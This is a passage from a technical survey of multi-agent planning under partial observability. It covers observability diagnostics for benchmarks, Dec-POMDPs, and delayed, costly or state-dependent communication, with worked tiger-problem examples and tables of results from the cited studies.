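| Memory–reactive gap | How much more reward policies with memory earn than policies without it |
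| History–action relevance | How much an agent's history reveals about its action, beyond its current observation |
| Observation–action relevance | How much an agent's current observation reveals about its action |
| Private information flow | How much one agent's history and observation reveal about another's action, beyond what the other agent knows |
| Action–action coupling | How closely two agents' simultaneous actions are linked, beyond what their current observations explain |
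| Directed action information | How much one agent's past reveals about another's next action, beyond the other's own past |

All but the first are forms of mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another. For example, history–action relevance is $I(H;A\mid O)$, where $H$ is the agent's history, $A$ its action and $O$ its current observation. Estimates of mutual information tend to be above zero even when there is no link. The study therefore shuffles each agent's actions within an episode, recomputes the estimate, and counts a link only if the original estimate is higher than the shuffled one.

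A scenario passes the memory test if memory raises the reward significantly and the policy uses its history. The other three tests each use one of the last three diagnostics.

| Benchmark | Memory helps | Teammate's private information predicts actions | Simultaneous coordination | Coordination over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (particles moving between landmarks) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
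| SMAX, original StarCraft maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax (agents sharing one robot body) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi (a card game) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked (cooks in one kitchen) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
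| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

Policies made some use of their history in all 37 scenarios, but doing so significantly increased reward in only 16 (43%). That figure slightly exaggerates the problem because it includes the five original Overcooked layouts, which are fully observable, so memory would not be expected to help in them. Without those layouts, the count is 16 of 32.

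A test that finds no benefit from memory also doesn't prove that memory is useless. In one of the fully observable Overcooked layouts, the policies with memory scored 220 points lower than those without it. Memory can't lower the best possible score, so these policies must have trained less well, and the same could have happened elsewhere. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to remember hints, yet memory didn't significantly improve the results of either learning algorithm. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning* describes its results as properties of the learned policies and notes that stronger algorithms might give different results.

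All 12 StarCraft maps pass the memory test. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a policy that ignores its observations can win some battles even if memory would help it win more. SMAX is also a reimplementation, not the original game. Private information mattered on two thirds of the maps in both versions, so the redesign had less effect on it than intended, although three new maps are too few to tell much.

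These tests concern agents with separate observations. For an MPOMDP, the corresponding question is whether the team needs its joint history or only its latest joint observation, and pooling may make memory less important. In the two-agent tiger problem, for example, a team that remembers only its last joint action and joint observation can open a door if both agents have just listened and heard the same side, and listen otherwise. Over eight steps, this policy earns 47.52, the same as QMDP and almost the optimal 47.72. When one agent hears "left" and the other "right", the belief returns to one half, so older observations are not worth remembering. The standard tiger problem therefore tests whether a planner accounts for the value of listening, but not whether it can keep an accurate belief for long.

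Designers can check some of this before they run a planner. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* measures how often an agent can see its partner through windows of different sizes. With a 3 by 3 window, the partner was never visible on one of the four layouts. With windows of 9 by 9 or more, the partner was visible so often that the test would have been hard to distinguish from one with full observability. The study used a 7 by 7 window.

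### The same task under both conditions

The most direct evidence comes from *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, which runs the same methods on the PARTNR household tasks with and without full observability. Besides the Llama 70B runs mentioned earlier, it includes runs with the smaller Llama 8B and runs in which the agents never exchange what they know about the objects.

| | Llama 8B: success | Llama 8B: steps | Llama 70B: success | Llama 70B: steps |
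|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects hidden, no exchange | 60.9% | 4,214 | 76.0% | 3,056 |
| Objects hidden, exchange in the same room | 54.3% | 4,914 | 76.9% | 3,041 |
| All objects known | 64.7% | 2,383 | 76.9% | 1,742 |

For the larger model, full observability cut the number of steps by 43% but hardly changed the success rate. Much of the time saved had been spent searching. Most of the redundant work remained: the model's measure of unnecessary rearrangements fell only from 36.5% to 31.5% between its best settings. Each agent chose its own actions, so both could still decide to fetch the same object.

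The smaller model did worse when the agents exchanged information. Pynadath and Tambe's proof that sharing every observation can't hurt a team applies to optimal policies, and this model may have been unable to process the extra information.

The study tested two changes to the planners, both with hidden objects and with full observability. Asking each agent to predict its partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons with hidden objects and in all four with full observability. That conclusion carried over, although the larger model lost 3.1 to 4.8 percentage points with hidden objects and at most 1.6 with full observability. Telling the agents what their partner was doing had a less consistent effect. When agents exchanged no object knowledge, it lengthened the larger model's episodes by 12% with hidden objects and shortened them by 8% with full observability. But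 each figure comes from a single run of 1,000 tasks. The agents also received this information only while in the same room as their partner when objects were hidden, and all the time with full observability.

The study of unfamiliar partners compares three learning methods in a cooking game, Burrito. It trained each method once with local views and once with full observation, and then tested it with the same 12 partners, which always had local views. The average scores were:

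| Method | Trained and tested with a local view | Trained and tested with full observation |
|---|---|---|
| PIP | 249.0 | 256.2 |
| GOAT | 165.5 | 103.0 |
| GAMMA | 163.3 | 143.3 |

Full observation raised PIP's score only slightly and lowered those of GOAT and GAMMA. PIP led under both conditions. GOAT and GAMMA were 40 points apart with full observation but practically tied with local views, so the difference between them did not carry over. The likely reason is the mismatch described earlier between training and test partners, and *Predicting Intention of Partner* suggests that GOAT was especially sensitive to it. The comparison also uses only the most open of the four layouts, where the least is hidden.

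Rankings can also change for reasons unrelated to observability. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 learning algorithms on fully cooperative tasks, in which the team has no opponents. Several algorithms that had led on SMAC or simulated football did worse than standard baselines on these tasks. SMAC, simulated football and the cooperative tasks all hide part of the state, so if rankings changed between an MMDP and a different hidden-state problem, that would not show that the hidden state caused the change.

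None of these studies uses tree search. A language model receives its observations as text, and a trained policy can learn behavior that works despite missing information. Neither keeps a set of particles that can run out or spreads a limited number of simulations over joint actions, so the results don't measure how much a tree search loses when the state is hidden. They do show that hiding the state may change which method performs better in one pair but not in another, and that this may depend on the performance measure.

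For tree search, the closest evidence comes from comparisons of Max-Plus with variable elimination. Max-Plus did at least as well in most of Choudhury and colleagues' fully observed tests, while variable elimination did better on two of Galesloot and colleagues' three hidden-state problems. But the two groups used different domains, programs and graphs, and neither tested the same domain with both full observability and a hidden state.

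### A test with three conditions

A direct test would run the same planners on the same domain, with the same computing budget, under three conditions:

1. The team sees the state before every decision.
2. The state is hidden, and every simulation starts from a state drawn from the exact belief.
3. The state is hidden, and every simulation starts from a particle in an approximate belief.

Gupta and colleagues use the same principle to study learned policies. They keep the particle filter and learning procedure fixed and vary only how the policy receives the belief.

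Suppose one planner beats another in the first condition. If it also wins in the second and third, the result carries over for that domain. If it wins in the second but not the third, its search works with a hidden state but is more sensitive than the other planner's to errors in the belief. If it loses its lead in the second, particles can't be the cause. The planner may be undervaluing information, as in the example with two listening agents, or it may be spreading its simulations over too many histories.

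The difference between a planner's scores in the second and third conditions is the reward it loses by using an approximate belief. The difference between the first and second includes reward that no planner could have earned without seeing the state, so that part of the difference should not be attributed to poor search.

The second condition is the hard one to meet. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* notes that planners which update an exact belief at every branch are limited to small problems. But here the planner needs the exact belief only at the root, once per real step, and can simulate single states below it. A suitable domain is firefighting in a line, with fires that don't spread. If the houses' fire levels are independent at the start, they remain independent given the joint history, because each observation concerns only one house. The exact belief for 64 agents and 65 houses then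 consists of three probabilities per house, one for each fire level, or 195 numbers. The team still has $2^{64}$ joint actions, and a joint particle filter would still do badly.

Testing on firefighting alone would not be enough, since Galesloot's thesis suggests that a good plan for that problem doesn't need an accurate belief. One could add an "inspect" action that reveals the fire level at one house but carries a small reward penalty. The team would then have to decide when the information is worth the penalty, and the exact belief would be just as easy to compute.

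A comparison at equal budget also has to define the budget. Tan and Xu point out that a planner that simulates particle sets calls the simulator once per particle at each node, while one that simulates single states calls it only once. With 10,000 simulator calls per decision and ten steps per simulation, the single-state planner can run 1,000 simulations, but a planner with ten-particle sets can run only about 100 if it simulates every step afresh. If both ran 1,000 simulations, the particle-set planner would use up to about ten times as many simulator calls. The fairest comparison would report results for equal time and for equal numbers of simulator calls.

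The first and second conditions still differ in both what the team knows and how the tree branches, because showing the state changes both. A fourth condition could separate these effects. The team would see the state before each real decision, but the simulated team below the root would receive only the ordinary observations. This condition would differ from the first only in how the tree branches, and from the second only in the starting belief.

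## When agents cannot share everything they observe

POMCP can plan for a whole team with one tree because every agent knows the joint history. After each real step, all the agents move to the same node and start from the same particles. They can't do this if some of their observations stay private.

Suppose both agents in the tiger problem have listened once and have one step left. The tree has a node for each of the four joint observations. If the first agent heard "left", it knows the real history is ⟨left, left⟩ or ⟨left, right⟩, but not which. The best joint action is for both agents to open the right door after ⟨left, left⟩ and to listen after ⟨left, right⟩.

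The agent could instead run POMCP on its own observations, as if it also controlled its partner. After hearing "left", it believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, so it expects a reward of $0.85\times20-0.15\times50=9.5$ if both agents open the right door. But a partner that heard "right" makes the opposite plan and opens the left door, so the two agents open different doors. Averaged over everything the two agents may hear, the expected reward for this step is −12.175.

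Asmar and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*, tested agents that plan in this way. Over 50 steps with $\gamma=0.9$, two of them earned −68.1 on average, while a team that pooled its observations earned 59.5. Agents that alternately listen and open a door would have a value $V$ that satisfies

$$V=-2+0.9\,(-12.175+0.9\,V),$$

which gives −68.2, so the mismatched plans explain the result almost exactly. The agents would have lost only about 20 by listening forever.

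0.85 is the correct belief for an agent that has heard one report, so a better particle filter wouldn't help. The agent also has to predict what its partner will do, which depends on what the partner has heard and on the partner's policy. Oliehoek and Amato describe a "multiagent belief", a joint distribution over the state and the policies the other agents will follow from now on. But the planner is trying to find those policies, so it has to make assumptions about them before it can compute this belief.

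### The decentralized POMDP

A Dec-POMDP is a tuple $\langle D,S,A,T,\Omega,O,R,h,b_0\rangle$ with the same components as an MPOMDP. The difference is that agent $i$ must choose its action using only its own history:

$$h_{i,t}=(a_{i,0},o_{i,1},\dots,a_{i,t-1},o_{i,t})$$

With a finite horizon, some deterministic joint policy is always optimal. An agent that follows a deterministic policy can work out its past actions from its observations, so its policy $\pi_i$ only has to assign an action to each sequence of its own observations. An MPOMDP policy instead assigns a joint action to each belief.

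To evaluate a joint policy, the planner considers the observation sequences of all the agents, $\bar o=\langle\bar o_1,\dots,\bar o_n\rangle$, even though no agent will know them all:

$$V^\pi(s,\bar o)=R(s,\pi(\bar o))+\sum_{s'\in S}\sum_{o\in\Omega}\Pr(s',o\mid s,\pi(\bar o))\,V^\pi(s',\bar o\,o)$$

Here $\pi(\bar o)=\langle\pi_1(\bar o_1),\dots,\pi_n(\bar o_n)\rangle$, and $\bar o\,o$ is $\bar o$ with the new observations added.

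An agent must therefore take the same action in any two joint histories that look the same to it. For two steps of the tiger problem, there are 59,049 ways to assign joint actions to joint observation histories, but only 729 meet this condition. The rule "open a door if the reports agree, otherwise listen" is not among them, because the first agent would have to act differently after ⟨left, left⟩ and ⟨left, right⟩.

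With three steps, the best policy is for each agent to listen twice and then open a door only if its own two reports agree. An agent that has heard "left" twice believes with probability 0.97 that the tiger is on the left. It expects its partner to open the same door with probability 0.70, to listen with probability 0.26 and to open the other door with probability 0.04. The policy earns 5.19, the optimal value given earlier.

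### Messages that arrive late

Many real teams can share some information, but doing so takes time and resources. With a one-step delay, each agent learns what the others observed one step late. The agents could choose each joint action from the latest belief they all share, but they would then ignore their newest observations. In *Tree-based Solution Methods for Multiagent POMDPs with Delayed Communication*, Oliehoek and Spaan describe agents that base each action on the shared belief, the last joint action and their own newest observation. One application is protecting an electricity network, where a device that detects a serious fault can't wait for messages from other devices.

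Without discounting, the value of taking the joint action $a$ at the shared belief $b$ is

$$Q(b,a)=\rho(b,a)+\max_\beta\sum_{o\in\Omega}\Pr(o\mid b,a)\,Q(b^{a,o},\beta(o))$$

where $\beta(o)=\langle\beta_1(o_1),\dots,\beta_n(o_n)\rangle$ is a rule that gives each agent an action for each of its own observations. With instant sharing, the maximum would be inside the sum, and the planner could choose the best joint action for each joint observation separately. With the delay it has to compare whole rules, of which the tiger problem has 81. Finding the best rule is NP-complete in general.

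In the three-step tiger problem, the team listens twice and then opens a door if the first pair of reports agrees. The second pair arrives too late to pool. This plan earns 8.82, compared with 13.02 for instant sharing. With a delay of $k$ steps, each agent's rule depends on its last $k$ observations, so in the tiger problem the rule needs $2^k$ entries for each situation the agents know in common. If $k$ is as long as the horizon, no message arrives in time and the problem is a Dec-POMDP.

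### Messages that cost something

Goldman and Zilberstein's Dec-POMDP-Com adds a set of messages and a penalty for sending each one. The messages have no fixed meaning, so the planner must determine when an agent should send each one and how the others should respond.

A simpler approach lets the agents decide only when to exchange everything they know. Oliehoek and Amato describe a method by Becker and colleagues for problems where agents don't affect each other's states or observations. Each agent compares the team's expected reward with and without an exchange now, assuming that nobody will communicate later and that the other agents won't start an exchange. We can make the same comparison in the tiger problem when both agents have listened once and have one step left. After an exchange, they can expect a reward of 12.8 from the last step. Without one, their best option is to listen, for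 a reward of −2, so the exchange is worth up to 14.8.

Agents that assume they won't exchange information later may communicate too early, so Becker and colleagues also propose a version in which agents wait if an exchange would be worth more one step later. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011) plans further ahead by giving each agent an action that lasts several steps and a policy for when to exchange information.

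Sometimes an agent can tell from its own state that it doesn't need a message. In one of Oliehoek and Amato's examples, two robots can hand over a packet only if each is at the top of its own side of a square. A robot at the bottom should move regardless of what the other is doing, so a robot needs to ask for the other's position only when it is at the top.

### When the state determines who can talk

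Agents' physical actions often affect whether they can communicate later, for example when robots move out of radio range. The models with delays and costs leave this out. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* includes it in the semi-decentralized POMDP, or SDec-POMDP. For each agent $i$, $\tau_i$ is the time until the agent can next share information, and its distribution may depend on the state and the agents' actions. When $\tau_i=0$, the agent adds its history to a shared memory, called a blackboard, and takes its action from a joint policy based on that memory. When $\tau_i>0$, it follows a policy based on its own memory.

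An SDec-POMDP is an MPOMDP if every agent can always share, and a Dec-POMDP if none ever can. The paper also proves that the SDec-POMDP is equivalent to each of these two models, but it is still not as easy to solve as an MPOMDP. Converting it to an MPOMDP adds whole histories to the observations, which makes the problem vastly larger. In the worst case, solving an SDec-POMDP is as hard as solving a Dec-POMDP.

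The paper's exact planner, RS-SDA\*, searches over partial policies. For each one, it computes exact values over shared beliefs in the cases where the agents will have communicated, and searches over their separate histories in the cases where they won't have. The table gives optimal values for two agents, with the conditions for sharing taken from the paper's appendix.

| Problem | Steps | When the agents can share | Never share | Share under this condition | Always share |
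|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting, 3 houses | 5 | At the same house | −7.070 | −7.070 | −6.981 |
| Box pushing | 4 | Both on marked squares | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 |
| Mars rovers | 6 | Near the same undrilled drill site | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
| Mars rovers | 6 | Near the same unsurveyed site | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
| Maritime evacuation | 6 | One has arrived, the other is one cell away | 3.18 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
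| Maritime evacuation | 7 | Same | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |
| Tiger | 8 | 75% chance after both listen | 12.22 | 27.22 | 47.72 |

In firefighting, even perfect sharing raises the value by only 0.089, and sharing only when agents are at the same house adds nothing. In box pushing, sharing on a few marked squares is as good as sharing everywhere. The Mars results suggest that where agents can communicate matters a great deal. Drilling requires both rovers at once, whereas one rover can survey a site alone. Over six steps, communicating near drill sites recovers almost all the benefit of full sharing, while communicating near survey sites recovers none.

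In the evacuation problem, an aircraft and a boat must work together to pick up a patient and reach a hospital. Each sees only whether it has reached its own target. Sharing observations hardly changes the value with six steps but doubles it with seven, probably because seven steps are just enough to reach the hospital. If each vehicle needs five successful moves and both transfers must work, the chance of a delivery is $0.85^5\times0.95^5\times0.95^2\approx0.31$. With a reward of 12 for the delivery and a penalty of 0.3 for the extra step, the expected gain is about 3.4. This matches the rise under full sharing from 3.20 with six steps to 6.62 with seven. A vehicle that attempts the handover alone loses 6, and without messages it can't know whether the other has arrived. Communicating at the handover lets the team recover 96% of the value of full sharing.

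### Acting together with different beliefs

A planner can also try to make agents choose the same joint action when their beliefs differ. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Shimron and Indelman, 2025) does this for two agents that know which of their observations they have shared.

Each agent first lists everything its partner might have observed but not shared. For each possibility, it works out which joint action would be best if the agents pooled all their data. It then adds up the probabilities of the possibilities that favor each joint action to get the chance that the action is best. If the highest chance is at least $1-\varepsilon$, the agent selects that joint action. Otherwise, it asks for communication. It then repeats the calculation from its partner's point of view, for each observation the partner might have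 made, to find the probability that the partner will select the same joint action.

When an agent has heard "left" once and has one step remaining, the probability that its partner also heard "left" is 0.745, so "both open right" is the best joint action with that probability. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, the agent selects this action. A partner that heard "left" would do the same, so the probability that the agents select the same joint action is also 0.745. Shimron and Indelman multiply the two probabilities to get the chance that both agents select the best joint action, which here gives 0.555. Multiplying is correct only if the events are independent, but here both happen exactly when the partner heard "left", so the correct figure is 0.745.

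A high chance of choosing the best joint action also doesn't guarantee a high expected reward. In this example, the agents open different doors in the remaining 25.5% of cases, and the penalty lowers their average reward to −12.175. They should therefore communicate if they can, and with $\varepsilon=0.2$ they would. The right threshold depends on the size of the penalty for a mismatch.

Agents that agree on a joint action may still benefit from sharing data, because otherwise each acts on a less accurate belief than the team could have. The method therefore estimates how much the unshared data would change the expected reward, and the agents communicate if that change exceeds a second threshold, $\delta$.

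Shimron and Indelman tested the method on fire detection, where the reward is higher the less uncertain the agents are about which cells of a grid are burning. On a 2 by 2 grid, each agent had privately observed the same cell and found it empty. Based on its own observation alone, each agent would still choose to have both check that cell, but given the pooled observations, it would be better for both to check another one. Their method chose the other cell without the agents exchanging any observations. Its score, based on the uncertainty left after pooling all the data, was −1.31, the same as for a planner with full sharing. Planners that used only each agent's own information scored −1.37.

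On a 4 by 4 grid, the method scored −7.45, compared with −7.44 for full sharing and −7.55 for an earlier method that checks only whether the agents agree. With both methods, the agents communicated in about 12.5% of cases and still chose inconsistent actions in about 25%. The reported spreads were around ±0.4, so the 0.10 difference between the two methods is weak evidence that the new one is better. With a stricter $\delta$, the agents communicated in 62.5% of cases and were less uncertain individually, but they were no more consistent.

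The plans are also open-loop, meaning that the agents fix a sequence of joint actions in advance and cannot adapt it to what they observe. This works for fire detection because the reward measures uncertainty. In the tiger problem, such a planner would undervalue listening, because what the agents hear could not change their next action. Computation also grows with the number of one agent's possible private histories multiplied by the number of the other's.

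### Sharing only suggested actions

People often coordinate by suggesting what to do, without listing their evidence. *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (2022) treats a suggestion as an extra observation that depends on the state. But a suggestion from an agent that can't see the state depends on what that agent believes. A later paper by Asmar and Kochenderfer, *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*, therefore uses suggestions to infer the other agents' beliefs. Its method, MCAS, is for teams that exchange only suggested joint actions.

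Before the agents act, the planner computes a policy for each agent as if that agent directed the whole team using only its own observations. It also computes one policy for pooled observations. One agent then acts as coordinator and repeats these steps:

1. For each other agent, keep a set of beliefs that the agent might hold.
2. Receive a suggested joint action from each agent, and remove the beliefs for which that agent's policy would have suggested something else.
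3. Combine one remaining belief for each agent with the coordinator's own belief, and look up a joint action in the policy for pooled observations.
4. Broadcast that joint action, which all the agents carry out.
5. Update every remaining belief for each observation that the agent might have received.

Because every agent knows the last joint action, the update in the fifth step multiplies the number of beliefs only by the number of individual observations. The coordinator merges nearly identical beliefs and keeps at most 200 per agent. If several combinations remain in the third step, the coordinator picks the one that the most observation paths lead to.

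To combine beliefs, the coordinator multiplies the probabilities that the agents give to each state and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Two agents that have each heard "left" have beliefs of 0.85, which combine to 0.9698, the same value they would get by pooling their reports. The method is less accurate when the agents start with shared information, because it counts that information once per agent. If the tiger started on the left with probability 0.6, the combined belief would be 0.986 instead of the correct 0.980. When Asmar and Kochenderfer combined the agents' true beliefs, the results on most problems were close to those with pooled observations. The clearest loss was from 5.8 to 5.3, on a problem where two agents had to meet on a 2 by 2 grid.

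These are some of their average discounted rewards over 2,000 runs. All but the tiger problem are harder versions of standard benchmarks.

| Problem | Observations pooled | Suggestions shared (MCAS) | One agent directs the team alone | Separate plans, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 2 agents | 59.5 | 58.5 | 34.3 | −68.1 |
| Meeting on a 3 by 3 grid, 3 agents | 6.4 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
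| Meeting on a 27-cell grid, 2 agents | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Box pushing with unreliable sensors, 2 agents | 204.3 | 199.8 | 178.8 | 138.5 |
| Mars rovers with a random start, 2 agents | 23.9 | 19.8 | 16.4 | 15.3 |

Suggestions work well in the tiger problem because they reveal what the agents heard. An agent directing the team alone would open a door after a single report. That policy is worth about 34.5, consistent with the 34.3 in the table. The door an agent suggests therefore reveals its report. If the agent suggested listening regardless of what it heard, the coordinator would learn nothing from the suggestion.

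In the Mars rover problem, different beliefs more often lead to the same suggested action. To test whether this lowered the score, Asmar and Kochenderfer had agents also report which region of their policy's belief space they were in, since several regions can share an action. The score then rose from 19.8 to 23.9, the same as with pooled observations. In box pushing with unreliable sensors, the set of possible beliefs exceeded the limit of 200 in 88% of runs when agents sent only actions, but MCAS still came close to the pooled score.

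MCAS requires free, instant and noiseless messages and a coordinator that knows the other agents' policies. For n agents, the planner must also solve n + 1 centralized problems, each with the full set of joint actions, so the method reduces communication but not the number of joint actions.

Asmar and Kochenderfer used policies computed offline and left online planners for future work. With POMCP, the coordinator would need a separate search for each belief it checks. Because it checks the beliefs before cutting the set back to 200, each step could require up to 200 searches per possible observation for each other agent. POMCP also chooses actions using random simulations, so two searches from the same belief may return different actions, and the coordinator could discard the belief its partner holds.
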